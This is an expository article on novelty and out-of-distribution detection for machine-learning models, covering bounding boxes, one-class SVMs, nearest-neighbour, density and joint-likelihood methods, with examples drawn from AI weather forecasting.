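# Novelty detection: flagging inputs that lie outside a machine-learning model's training data

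## What it means for an input to lie outside the training data

Novelty detection is the task of deciding whether a new input resembles the examples a machine-learning model was trained on. It is needed because most models have no built-in way to abstain. A trained neural network, for example, produces an output for any input of the right size, even pure noise. A novelty detector runs alongside the model, scores how unfamiliar each input is, and flags those whose score passes a cutoff.

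GenCast-mini, a small AI weather model from Google DeepMind, was trained on weather from 1979 to 2018, according to *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026). Weather can fall outside such a record. Watson (2022), in *Machine learning applications for weather and climate need greater focus on extremes*, cites the 2021 heatwave in the northwestern United States and western Canada, which beat earlier temperature records in Portland by 5°C, and 14-day rainfall totals in Kerala, India, that exceeded 30 standard deviations. If GenCast-mini were given the atmosphere over Portland at the height of that heatwave, it would return a forecast in its usual format, with no indication that the starting state was hotter than any in its training data for that location. A forecaster who saw only the output would have little basis for judging whether the forecast was good.

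### Training distribution, support and shift

The training distribution, written *P*, is the probability distribution that produced the model's training examples. Nobody has *P* itself, only the sample. Its support is the region of input space where *P* has positive probability. An input is in-distribution if it comes from *P* and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from some other distribution *Q*. Statisticians can phrase the problem as a hypothesis test, as in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026): given a sample from *P* and one new point from *Q*, decide between

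$$H_0: P = Q \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_1: P \neq Q.$$

A single input is weak evidence about the distribution it came from. If another distribution *Q* overlaps heavily with the training distribution *P*, most inputs drawn from *Q* resemble the training data, and no detector can pick them out.

The support sounds like the natural boundary between familiar and unfamiliar, but on its own it does little work. If temperature follows a bell curve, every temperature has positive density, and 60°C in Portland lies inside the support. Working detectors draw a tighter line. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, looked for a simple region *S* of input space such that a fresh draw from *P* lands outside it with a probability ν that the user picks in advance:

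$$\Pr_{x \sim P}(x \notin S) = \nu.$$

With ν = 0.01 the region holds 99% of the probability, and an input counts as novel when it falls outside.

The region that training data covers can have gaps. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a collection of cat and dog photographs in which missing breeds leave gaps in the middle of the data as well as at its edges. With inputs as large as images, gaps are everywhere. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, cite a finding that new images almost never fall within the convex hull of the training images (the smallest region without dents that contains them all), even when both sets come from the same collection. They conclude that, strictly speaking, only the training examples themselves are unambiguously in-distribution.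 Someone has to choose any wider boundary.

*Q* can differ from *P* in two main ways. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the same answers still apply. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, mention the move from handwritten to typed characters, where an A is still labeled A. Under semantic shift, none of the answers the model can give is right, as when a classifier trained to recognize only cats and dogs receives an image of an airplane.

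Most detection research concerns semantic shift. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this is because people usually want a model to keep working under covariate shift, when only the appearance of the inputs changes, and rejecting those inputs wastes usable answers. They make an exception for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a model should perhaps answer only for inputs that closely match its training data. Unprecedented weather is a covariate shift, so forecasters face a somewhat different problem from the one most of this research addresses. An atmosphere hotter than any on record still follows the same physics, and a good enough model might predict its next state.

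### Neighboring tasks and a short history

Novelty detection, in the strict sense, starts from a training sample that holds only familiar examples and judges inputs that arrive later, whereas outlier detection looks for odd members within a sample that is already mixed. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, part of the manual for the popular Python library scikit-learn, explains that outlier detectors therefore have to assume that outliers do not cluster together, while novelties can form a dense cluster as long as it lies where the training data is sparse. For example, if a broken thermometer reports the same absurd value a thousand times, those readings look like another normal kind of weather in a mixed sample, but they stand out at once against a clean record.

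OOD detection, the deep-learning branch of the subject, usually begins with a classifier that sorts inputs into many classes. The detector has to flag unfamiliar inputs without reducing the classifier's accuracy on familiar ones.

Engineering strongly influenced the older methods. Operators of helicopter gearboxes and nuclear plants have long records of normal operation but few or none of disasters, so they fit a model to the normal class alone. Researchers named this approach one-class classification in 1996. Two years earlier, *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* had identified novel input data as an important source of error in industrial neural networks and tested a measure of novelty on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. The 1999 method of Schölkopf and colleagues developed into the one-class support vector machine, which scikit-learn still includes.

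Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) revisited the question with deep networks in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They fed random noise to a network that recognized handwritten digits, and the network assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. That figure makes no sense as the chance that the noise was that digit. But real digits tended to get even higher probabilities, so comparing these probabilities across inputs separated digits from noise fairly well. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the 2016 paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

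Many methods followed, most of which use the outputs or internal activations of a trained classifier. The number of terms grew too, and Yang and colleagues wrote their survey partly to sort out five research areas that had developed separately under overlapping names. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, found that models that learn from images and text together had blurred the boundaries between these areas again.

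### Score, cutoff and response

A detector in use has three parts. The score *s*(*x*) measures how unfamiliar the input *x* is. The cutoff λ is the score at which flagging starts. The response is whatever happens after a flag. If *f* is the prediction model and *r* is the fallback, the whole system computes

$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } s(x) < \lambda \\ r(x) & \text{if } s(x) \ge \lambda. \end{cases}$$

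Valdenegro-Toro writes the score and cutoff in this form and warns that some methods reverse the scale, giving strange inputs low scores. The fallback *r* might be a refusal, a message to a person or another model's answer. Yang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that issues a warning and hands control to the driver when it meets an unusual scene.

The score need not be a probability or have a natural unit, so a value of λ has no clear meaning until someone ties it to an error rate. This step is called detector calibration, and it usually relies on a calibration set of familiar examples kept out of training.

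Errors come in two kinds. The false alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that it fails to flag. Here are invented counts from a test with 1,000 in-distribution inputs and 200 OOD ones:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Out-of-distribution | 140 | 60 | 200 |

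The false alarm rate is 50/1,000, or 5%. The miss rate is 60/200, or 30%. This cutoff accepts 95% of the in-distribution inputs, and the miss rate at such a cutoff is called the detector's FPR95. FPR stands for "false positive rate", because this literature often treats "in-distribution" as the positive result, so a novel input that the detector accepts is a false positive. In the leading example of *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), a new detector called ODIN reduced the FPR95 from an earlier method's 34.7% to 4.3%.

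A stricter cutoff lowers one error rate and raises the other. To compare detectors without choosing a cutoff, researchers report the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms at every possible cutoff. It has a simpler reading as a probability:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\big(s(x_{\text{out}}) > s(x_{\text{in}})\big),$$

where the two inputs are random draws, one OOD and one in-distribution. The test above allows 200 × 1,000 = 200,000 such pairs. If the OOD input has the higher score in 184,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel, who adopted the measure for this field, cautioned that it is not ideal when one kind of input is far more common than the other, which is the normal situation for anyone watching for rare events.

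### How weather models work

A physics-based weather model starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere and solves the equations of atmospheric motion forward in time. The main one here is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). An AI weather model is a neural network that has learned from past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its current state. Most such models reach day ten by taking their own output as the next input, so a forecast that starts from ordinary conditions can still reach states unlike the training data. The models are trained on reanalysis, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, and most use the ECMWF reanalysis called ERA5. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather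 prediction models*, note that an AI forecast takes minutes on a single graphics processor, though most AI models still get their starting conditions from a physics-based system. The equations apply equally to weather outside the historical record, as Van Velthoven and colleagues observe, but a network trained on that record might perform differently there.

The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting state grow until many outcomes are possible. Forecasters therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same time whose spread expresses the uncertainty. If 10 of 50 members predict a temperature above 40°C tomorrow, the forecast probability is 20%. Forecast calibration, which is unrelated to calibrating a detector, means that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. The first prominent AI weather models issued a single forecast, and because their training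 minimized squared error, they learned to predict the average of the possible futures, which flattens the peaks. Newer ones produce ensembles, but the actual temperature can still fall outside an ensemble's range. Wessel and colleagues show a forecast for London at 12 UTC on 19 July 2022, during that summer's heatwave, in which every member of the physics-based IFS ensemble, run 84 hours earlier, was below the temperature that occurred.

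### Rare, novel and wrong

Rare inputs, novel inputs and inputs that the model gets wrong are different categories, though people often treat them as the same. A detector that works well for one can be nearly useless for another.

An input is rare if *P* gives it low probability. Meteorologists express rarity as a return period, the average time between events at least as severe. Watson criticizes many studies for calling a day extreme if it passes the 90th to 99th percentile, which happens every 10 to 100 days. Forty years of daily data include almost 150 days beyond the 99th percentile at each location, which is plenty for a model to learn from. A storm with a 20-year return period occurs only about twice at any one place in that time, but it may still be familiar to a global model whose training data include similar storms over other oceans. Li and colleagues likewise note that an input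 from a low-probability part of the training distribution need not mean that the distribution has changed.

The distinction is less clear for a gray swan, a physically possible event so rare that the training record holds few or no examples. *P* may include the event, but the model has little or nothing to learn it from. A detector that uses the same record cannot distinguish an event that was always possible from one that has only just become possible. Climate change has made newly possible events more likely. Van Velthoven and colleagues report that record heat over land now occurs several times more often than it would in a stable climate, so current weather comes from a somewhat different distribution than the weather of 1979 to 2018.

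Ordinary weather can also produce inputs outside the training data. Guérin and colleagues list sensor failures among the causes of covariate shift. If a replacement instrument reads two degrees too warm, a mild afternoon can give the model a combination of values that never appeared in its training data. A smaller shift occurs when an AI model trained on ERA5 starts its forecasts from ECMWF's operational data, because the two datasets differ slightly in their long-run statistics. Google's WeatherNext 2, which starts from the operational data, was trained first on ERA5 and then on that data.

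An input's novelty is only loosely connected to whether the model gets it wrong, as an experiment by Guérin and colleagues shows. They took a network that classified 93.7% of a set of test photographs correctly and brightened the photographs step by step. Accuracy fell to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, to 55.2% at 3 and to 37.9% at 4. Nothing on this scale marks where the training distribution ends. A detector that rejected every photograph at factor 2 would discard about four correct classifications for each wrong one. A perfect novelty detector would accept all the untouched photographs, which are as in-distribution as test images get, even though the network misclassified 6.3% of them.

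Their proposal is to aim at the errors directly. They define the scope of a model as the set of inputs on which it is correct,

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where Ω(*x*) is the true answer, and they judge a detector by how well it flags everything outside that set. The definition avoids arguments about where a distribution stops. It also belongs to one particular model, since a different network makes different mistakes. Carrying it over to weather takes an extra decision, because no forecast of temperature is exactly right and somebody has to say how many degrees of error are acceptable. Other researchers keep the two goals apart: Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, list the search for wrong answers on familiar inputs as a task of its own, misclassification detection.

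Under semantic shift, the difference matters less, at least in one direction. A cat-dog classifier cannot be right about an airplane, so flagging the airplane always prevents an error. In weather forecasting, however, a model can produce a useful forecast even for unprecedented conditions. In tests on 2022 data, Van Velthoven and colleagues found that AI ensembles beat the physics-based IFS ensemble on record heat at almost every lead time. Forecasts can also be poor when the atmosphere looks familiar, because small errors in the starting state grow quickly on some days.

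## Detectors that model the training data

The simplest novelty detectors learn what the training inputs look like and measure how badly a new input fits. They don't use the prediction model, so one detector can run beside any model trained on the same data. The methods differ mainly in how closely they follow the shape of the data and how they treat the empty space between examples.

### The bounding box

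A bounding box stores the smallest and largest training value of each variable and flags any input in which a variable falls outside that range. It takes little computation, and its alarms are easy to interpret because users can see which variable was out of range and by how much.

But the box checks variables one at a time, so it misses impossible combinations. In an invented station record, temperature runs from −15 to 38°C and specific humidity, the mass of water vapor in a kilogram of air, runs from 0.5 to 20 grams. The box accepts a reading of −5°C with 18 grams of vapor because each value is within its range. At sea-level pressure, though, air that cold can hold only about 2.6 grams before the excess condenses.

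Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, criticize range checks in environmental mapping on these grounds and because the box includes any gaps in the middle of the data. The empty share of the box grows quickly with the number of variables. A disc that just fits inside a square covers 79% of it, while a ball that just fits inside a ten-dimensional box fills 0.25%. A single faulty reading can also stretch the box permanently. If one training temperature is wrongly recorded as 60°C, the check accepts every temperature up to 60°C.

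### The one-class support vector machine

A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary that can bend around the data. It measures the similarity of two inputs with a radial kernel,

$$\kappa(x, x') = \exp\left(-\gamma \lVert x - x' \rVert^2\right),$$

which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The setting γ controls how fast it falls, so a large γ means a narrow kernel. The familiarity of a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the *n* training examples:

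$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \, \kappa(x, x_i).$$

The detector flags *x* when *g*(*x*) falls below a cutoff ρ. High values mean familiar, the reverse of the usual novelty score.

Training chooses the weights by solving

$$\min_{\alpha} \; \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j \, \kappa(x_i, x_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \alpha_i \le \frac{1}{\nu n}, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

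Weight on two similar examples makes the sum large, so minimizing it moves weight out of the crowded interior and toward the edges of the data. Many examples can end up with zero weight. The rest are the support vectors, and only they affect the score of a new input. Schölkopf (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, describes the result as an expansion in "a potentially small subset of the training data". Geometrically, the kernel implicitly places every input on a sphere in a space of very many dimensions, and the machine finds the flat surface that separates the training examples from the origin by the widest margin. The cutoff ρ is the value of *g* at any support vector whose weight is below the ceiling 1/(ν*n*).

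The regularization parameter ν, between 0 and 1, sets that ceiling at 1/(ν*n*). The weights add up to 1, so at least ν*n* examples must be support vectors. Training examples outside the boundary always have the maximum weight, so there can be at most ν*n* of them. The manual page for scikit-learn's *sklearn.svm.OneClassSVM* describes ν as an upper bound on the fraction of training errors and a lower bound on the fraction of support vectors. Its default is 0.5, so up to half of the training data can fall outside the boundary. At ν = 1 every weight must equal 1/*n*, and *g* becomes a plain average of bumps centered on the examples, which is a classical estimate of the data's density.

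A case with three training examples can be solved by hand. Let the two coordinates be temperature and humidity in standard units, and let the examples be a cold, dry day (−1, −1), an average day (0, 0) and a warm, moist day (1, 1). With γ = 0.5 the kernel is 0.368 between neighboring days and 0.018 between the two extremes. With ν = 0.1 the ceiling is 3.3 and never binds. The solution gives the outer days a weight of 0.409 each and the average day 0.183, with ρ = 0.483. For a mildly warm, moist day at (0.5, 0.5),

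$$g = 0.409 \times 0.105 + 0.183 \times 0.779 + 0.409 \times 0.779 = 0.504,$$

which is above the cutoff, so the machine accepts it. A cold, very moist day at (−0.9, 0.9) scores only 0.215 and gets a flag, although it lies inside the bounding box. Solving the problem again with other kernel widths changes both verdicts:

| γ | Cutoff ρ | *g* at (0.5, 0.5) | *g* at (−0.9, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (wide) | 0.962 | 0.976, accepted | 0.964, accepted |
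| 0.5 | 0.483 | 0.504, accepted | 0.215, flagged |
| 50 (narrow) | 0.333 | 0.000, flagged | 0.000, flagged |

With the wide kernel, the familiar region is nearly a disc with the two extreme days at opposite ends, so it wrongly includes the implausible day. The narrow kernel shrinks the region to three small, separate areas, so even a day halfway between two training examples counts as novel.

*phepy* (Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues, 2026) tests several detectors on three artificial datasets simple enough to draw. In the line test, the training points form two groups along a straight line, and anything off the line is novel. In the circle test, the training points lie around a distorted circle with nothing inside it. The haystack test has ten variables, one of which is constant in training, and an input is novel whenever that variable changes. A one-class machine with a radial kernel did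 badly on all three tests. It assigned higher confidence to some points beside the line than to points on the line at its far ends, it accepted the interior of the circle, and its confidence in the haystack test hardly depended on the variable that determines novelty.

Those results are for a single one-class support vector machine, and a narrower kernel might well have excluded the middle of the circle. The haystack test is harder, because the kernel adds up differences over all ten variables, and ordinary variation in nine of them can hide a change in the tenth. A bounding box catches any change in the tenth variable, because that variable is constant in the training data and its minimum and maximum are the same. Running both detectors together takes little computation. Still, a one-class machine rather than a box proved useful inside a climate model.

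### Distance to the training examples

Nearest-neighbor detectors score a new input by its distance to the closest training example, or by its average distance to the *k* closest, without fitting a model first. Gaps in the data need no special treatment, since a point in the middle of a wide gap is far from every training example.

A given distance can mean different things in different places, though. If summer days in the training data lie close together and winter storms lie far apart, one cutoff for both will be too loose in summer or too strict in winter. The local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing how isolated the new input is with how isolated its neighbors are. Write *N*(*x*) for the *k* training examples nearest to *x*, and *d*ₖ(*o*) for the distance from an example *o* to its own *k*th neighbor. The local density at *x* is

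$$\text{lrd}(x) = \left[ \frac{1}{k} \sum_{o \in N(x)} \max\{ d(x,o),\, d_k(o) \} \right]^{-1},$$

and the score is the average density at the neighbors divided by the density at *x*:

$$\text{LOF}(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{o \in N(x)} \frac{\text{lrd}(o)}{\text{lrd}(x)}.$$

A value near 1 means the input is about as isolated as its neighbors. If summer days typically lie 0.1 units from their neighbors and winter storms 0.5 units from theirs, a new input 0.5 units from its neighbors scores about 5 if those neighbors are summer days and about 1 if they are storms.

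In the tests by Krumbiegel and colleagues, the local outlier factor did very well on the circle. It also followed the line, but it treated the two groups of points as separate and flagged the gap between them. Flagging the gap is a mistake only if the prediction model can interpolate across it, which cannot be determined from the inputs alone. On the haystack, the local outlier factor did better than the one-class machine but still failed.

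Distances become less informative as the number of variables grows. With 10,000 independent variables in standard units, two random inputs lie about 141 units apart, give or take 1. If one variable in a new input is five standard deviations from its mean, the input's typical distance to the training examples rises by less than 0.1, much less than the ordinary variation between distances. Weather variables are strongly correlated, so the problem is less severe in practice. But a global atmospheric state has far more than 10,000 values, and extreme heat over one city changes only a few of them.

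Meyer and Pebesma reduce the problem by giving more weight to the variables that matter to the prediction. They work on environmental maps, where a model learns from field samples at some locations and then predicts everywhere else. One global map of soil nematodes, for example, included predictions for central Africa and northeast Asia, although the training data had no samples from either. Their dissimilarity index rescales each variable *j* to standard units, multiplies it by its importance *w*ⱼ in the trained model, and measures ordinary straight-line distance:

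$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2 \, (x_{a,j} - x_{b,j})^2}, \qquad \text{DI}(x) = \frac{\min_i d(x, x_i)}{\bar{d}},$$

where *d̄* is the average distance between all pairs of training examples. The weights are the only thing the index takes from the prediction model. An index of 0 means that the new location matches a training example exactly, and above 1 it is farther from its nearest example than two training examples are from each other on average. In an illustration by Meyer and Pebesma, the nearest example is 114.05 units away and the average pair 124.1 units apart, which gives an index of 0.92.

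The cutoff comes from cross-validation, a procedure that divides the training data into parts (folds) and tests the model on each fold after training it on the others. Meyer and Pebesma compute the index of every training example, but measure its distance only to examples in other folds, because those are the ones the model had learned from when it was tested there. They discard outliers, meaning values above

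$$Q_{75} + 1.5\,(Q_{75} - Q_{25}),$$

where *Q*₂₅ and *Q*₇₅ are the 25th and 75th percentiles, and use the largest remaining value as the cutoff. Locations below it form the model's "area of applicability", where its average error should match the error measured in cross-validation. In the illustration above, 0.92 exceeds the cutoff.

They tested this on 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe, each with 25 to 100 sample points and 19 climate variables. The predictor was a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Errors inside the area matched the cross-validation error on average, and errors outside were much larger. In a case they examined closely, where the predicted quantity ranged from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside, compared with 0.08 in cross-validation. The index correlated with the actual error across locations at 0.71, or 0.62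 without the importance weights. Disagreement among the forest's trees, a common measure of uncertainty, did not track the errors.

The index is much worse at predicting the size of the error. When Meyer and Pebesma converted it into an expected error for each point inside the area, the estimates explained on average only 21% of the variation in the true error. The simulations also favored the method, because the target was a clear function of the climate variables and missing coverage caused most of the error. In the preprint of *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) warned that the estimates would track the true error less closely in harder tasks. They listed other open problems too. Taking the logarithm of a variable leaves a random forest's predictions unchanged but can greatly shift the boundary of the area. A location near one isolated sample gets the same index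 as a location surrounded by samples at that distance. The preprint set the cutoff at the 95th percentile of the training values, but the published paper replaced that rule.

The choice of folds matters as much as the formula. With 500 simulated samples in 50 tight clusters, random folds gave a cross-validation error of 0.019 and a small area of applicability, since almost every sample had a near-duplicate in another fold. Folds that kept each cluster whole gave an error of 0.036 and a much larger area. The true errors inside the two areas were roughly as estimated (0.022 and 0.046), so the user has to choose between them according to how much error is acceptable. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) describes software that picks the folds for which the distances between test and training samples best resemble those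 between the locations to be mapped and the training samples. Weather data are clustered in time in the same way. The hour after a training example is nearly a copy of it, so a random split by hour would produce a cutoff that flags almost any new storm.

### Density and the case against it

Density methods estimate *p*(*x*), the probability density of the training distribution, and flag inputs where it is low. The simplest version fits one multivariate bell curve with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Its negative log density is, up to a constant, half the squared Mahalanobis distance,

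$$D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu),$$

which discounts deviations along directions in which the data often vary. Suppose temperature and humidity, in standard units, have a correlation of 0.9. A warm, moist day at (2, 2) and a cold, moist day at (−2, 2) are equally far from the mean in a straight line. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9.

One bell curve can only describe data shaped like an ellipse. In the *phepy* tests the Mahalanobis distance did very well on the line and failed on the circle. It failed on the haystack too, which Krumbiegel and colleagues attribute to the number of dimensions. A constant variable also leaves the covariance matrix without an inverse, so the formula needs a patch before it can run at all. A Gaussian mixture, the weighted sum of several bell curves, can follow more complicated shapes. A normalizing flow goes further. It is a neural network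 *h* that transforms the data reversibly into a standard bell curve, which gives the density exactly:

$$\log p(x) = \log \mathcal{N}\big(h(x); 0, I\big) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial h}{\partial x} \right|.$$

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, learn to remove noise from corrupted examples, and researchers can also compute a probability density from the denoiser.

Autoencoders also model the training data, but without estimating its density. These networks compress an input through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it, and a poor reconstruction suggests a novel input. Krumbiegel and colleagues got much better results when they measured the reconstruction error by its Mahalanobis distance instead of its plain size. This version was close to ideal on the haystack test with a single unit in the narrow layer, but needed a wider layer for the circle test. On simulated data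 about atmospheric aerosols, it separated familiar inputs from obviously novel ones almost perfectly, but it gave the familiar inputs too little confidence. The other method they recommend, the Gaussian process, did well on all three toy tests. The computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of training examples, so it can't be used on large datasets unless most of the examples are discarded.

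Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect density would answer the wrong question. A detector needs the chance that *x* came from somewhere other than the training distribution. If *q* is the density of novel inputs and π is their share of all inputs, Bayes' rule gives the odds:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{\Pr(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

Without *q*, the density *p* alone does not determine this ratio.

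In their example, familiar data come from the standard bell curve N(0,1) and novel data from N(2,1). The ratio of the novel density to the familiar density, *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), is exp(2*x* − 2), so the best detector gives larger values higher novelty scores. A detector that uses the true density *p* gives high scores to both tails, and it scores −2.5 as more novel than 2. If both kinds of input are equally common, however, −2.5 is about 1,100 times more likely to be familiar than novel, and 2 is about 7 times more likely to be novel than familiar. The true density reaches an AUROC of 0.855, while a wrong density centered at −1 reaches 0.919. Moving the center further toward minus infinity makes the density fit the familiar data even worse, but brings the AUROC closer to the maximum of 0.921.

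That result depends on knowing where the novelties are. If they came from N(−2,1) instead, the detector built on the absurd density would score 0.079, far worse than guessing, while the true density would still score 0.855. The true density is therefore a reasonable hedge for someone who doesn't know what form novelty will take. But the example shows that a better density model is not necessarily a better detector. Li and colleagues found the same thing when they trained normalizing flows of several sizes on photographs of faces. The flows that fitted the faces best were not consistently the best at detecting other kinds of picture. A large diffusion model trained on everyday photographs did reasonably well at detecting images of plants and animals from another collection, but failed badly on close-ups of textures. It could often reconstruct noisy texture images accurately despite never having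 trained on them.

Density also depends on how a variable is measured, while the ratio *q*/*p* does not. If a variable is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its density is the same everywhere, so no value looks more novel than another. If the variable is then squared, the density of the new quantity *u* is 1/(2√*u*), which is lowest near 1. Squaring loses no information here, but values near 1 now look the most novel. This can happen in practice with humidity, which has several standard measures that are not proportional to each other.

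Another difficulty is that, in high dimensions, the densest point may be one that never occurs. For 10,000 independent standard normal variables, the density is highest at the origin, where every variable equals its average. But almost all random draws lie about 100 units from the origin, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Similarly, a day on which every location on Earth had exactly its average temperature would be very unusual. Typicality tests therefore check whether an input lies in the region that contains most of the probability, in this example by checking that its distance from the origin is close to 100.

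Li and colleagues reply that a typicality test still depends on an arbitrary choice of which features of the data to measure. If the test uses the average of the 10,000 values instead of their distance from the origin, the origin looks perfectly typical. An input in which every value equals 1 has a distance of exactly 100, so it passes the distance test, yet its average is 100 standard deviations from what random draws produce. In their other example, a collection holds 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, and a model learns the frequency of each breed. Any dog will then look about 100 times as novel as any cat, which is useless to someone who wants to detect animals other than dogs and cats.

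### Scoring the input and the prediction together

A detector can also aim at the model's errors instead of at novelty. Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, do this by scoring the input together with the model's prediction for it. Their certificate is the joint log-likelihood

$$\log p(x, y_{\text{pred}}) = \log p(x) + \log p(y_{\text{pred}} \mid x), \qquad y_{\text{pred}} = f(x).$$

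The term log *p*(*x*) is the ordinary density score. log *p*(*y*pred | *x*) is high when the prediction is typical for inputs like *x*.

A toy problem shows why the extra term helps. Raonić and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. The correct output was a slow wave for negative inputs and a very fast one for positive inputs. The network learned the slow half well but gave roughly the average value across the fast half. The input density is equal on both sides, so *p*(*x*) can't be used to detect the failure. In the joint distribution, the slow half is a thin, dense curve, while the fast half is spread over a wide area, so its likelihood is low.

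The procedure needs two separately trained networks. The prediction model *f* learns to map inputs to outputs, and a diffusion model learns the joint distribution of input-output pairs *z* = (*x*, *y*). For each new input:

1. Compute the prediction *f*(*x*) and join it to *x*.
2. Use the diffusion model to carry the pair along a smooth path from clean data (time 0) to pure noise (time *T*), adding up how much the path spreads or compresses the surrounding space. With *s* for the learned gradient of the log density and σ for the noise level, the certificate is

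$$\log p_0(z(0)) = \log p_T(z(T)) - \int_0^T \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_t^2 \, \nabla \cdot s(z(t);t)\, dt.$$

3. Flag the prediction if the certificate falls below a cutoff.

The cutoff is the median certificate of 32 training samples minus 1.5 standard deviations. If certificates followed a bell curve, that would flag about 7% of familiar inputs. With only four samples, the cutoff was too strict and flagged many more test inputs, and with 128 it was stable. Computing a certificate took 0.2 seconds on one graphics card, and a coarser approximation took 0.02 seconds with no loss of accuracy.

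Raonić and colleagues judged the certificate by whether it separated large errors from small ones, where "large" meant above the 95th percentile of errors on the samples that set the cutoff. Their AUROC is therefore the chance that a bad prediction gets a more suspicious certificate than a good one, which is a different test from telling novel inputs from familiar ones. They also tried other scores from the same joint diffusion model, based on the shape of the path from data to noise:

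| Test | Sorted correctly | AUROC, joint likelihood | AUROC, best other joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave equation | 85.5% | 0.936 | 0.946 |
| Fluid flow, one type in training | 99.4% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Fluid flow, three types in training | 94.7% | 0.992 | 0.918 |
| Humidity forecasts | 95.6% | 0.992 | 0.998 |

In the wave test, the certificate accepted a large error in 4% of all cases and flagged a small one in 10.5%. The joint likelihood was clearly the best score only on the mixed fluid flows, where including the prediction helped greatly. A likelihood based on the input alone sorted 40% of those cases correctly and gave its highest scores to a type of flow on which the model made large errors.

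That flow type, which starts from a sum of many sine waves, was in the training data, but the model had too few examples to learn it well, and the certificate flagged it. The certificate accepted examples of two flow types that were absent from training, and the model predicted them accurately. It therefore gave correct warnings about bad predictions, although it misidentified which flow types were new. However, Raonić and colleagues made this result easier to obtain by leaving the sine-wave flows out of the samples that set the cutoff, because the model's errors on them were so large. Drawing those samples from all the training data would have produced a different cutoff.

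The humidity test comes closest to weather forecasting. It used data from MERRA-2, a NASA reanalysis that draws on satellite observations. A network was trained to forecast humidity 12 hours ahead using South American data from 2016 to 2021, then tested on 2023 data from four regions. Certificates were high over South America, where errors were smallest. They were somewhat lower over Australia and Oceania, where most cases were flagged, and every case from Africa and Asia fell below the cutoff. The forecasts were more accurate than assuming that humidity would stay constant, but they were overly smooth because the network had no information on wind, temperature or pressure. Moving a model to another continent is a much larger change than a record-breaking day in the region it was trained on, and the experiment did not isolate such days.

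The theoretical argument for the certificate is an approximate inequality,

$$\log(\text{error}) \le a \log \varepsilon - \log p(x, y_{\text{pred}}) + \text{a small term},$$

where ε is the model's average error on the training distribution and *a* is a constant between 0 and 1. It starts from the fact that a quantity with a small average is rarely large. Raonić and colleagues call the relation heuristic, and it is weaker than it looks. One step assumes that *p* never exceeds 1, which holds for probabilities but not for densities, and a typical accepted wave in their own results had a log-likelihood of 19.78, a density far above 1. More seriously, the inequality holds "with high probability" only for cases drawn from the training distribution, so it guarantees nothing about the novel inputs that the certificate is supposed to catch. It also runs in one direction. A high likelihood implies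 a small error, but a low likelihood does not imply a large one, which fits the many harmless cases that the certificate flagged.

The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. With about 64 test cases whose true answers are known, a user can fit a curve that converts certificates into expected errors. For one wave, the curve predicted an error of 0.10 ± 0.02, and the actual error was 0.097. A user cannot choose between prediction models by comparing their certificates, because on the wave equation one network architecture received higher likelihoods than two others but made larger errors.

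## Detectors that read the prediction model itself

A trained network computes many numbers to produce its answer, and some of them tend to differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A detector can use those numbers with almost no extra computation and without a separate model of the training data. However, the network learned only the features useful for its own task, which may not include the ones that make a new input unusual.

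### Scores from the outputs

A classifier with *K* classes ends by computing one raw number per class, the logit *f*ₖ(*x*). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

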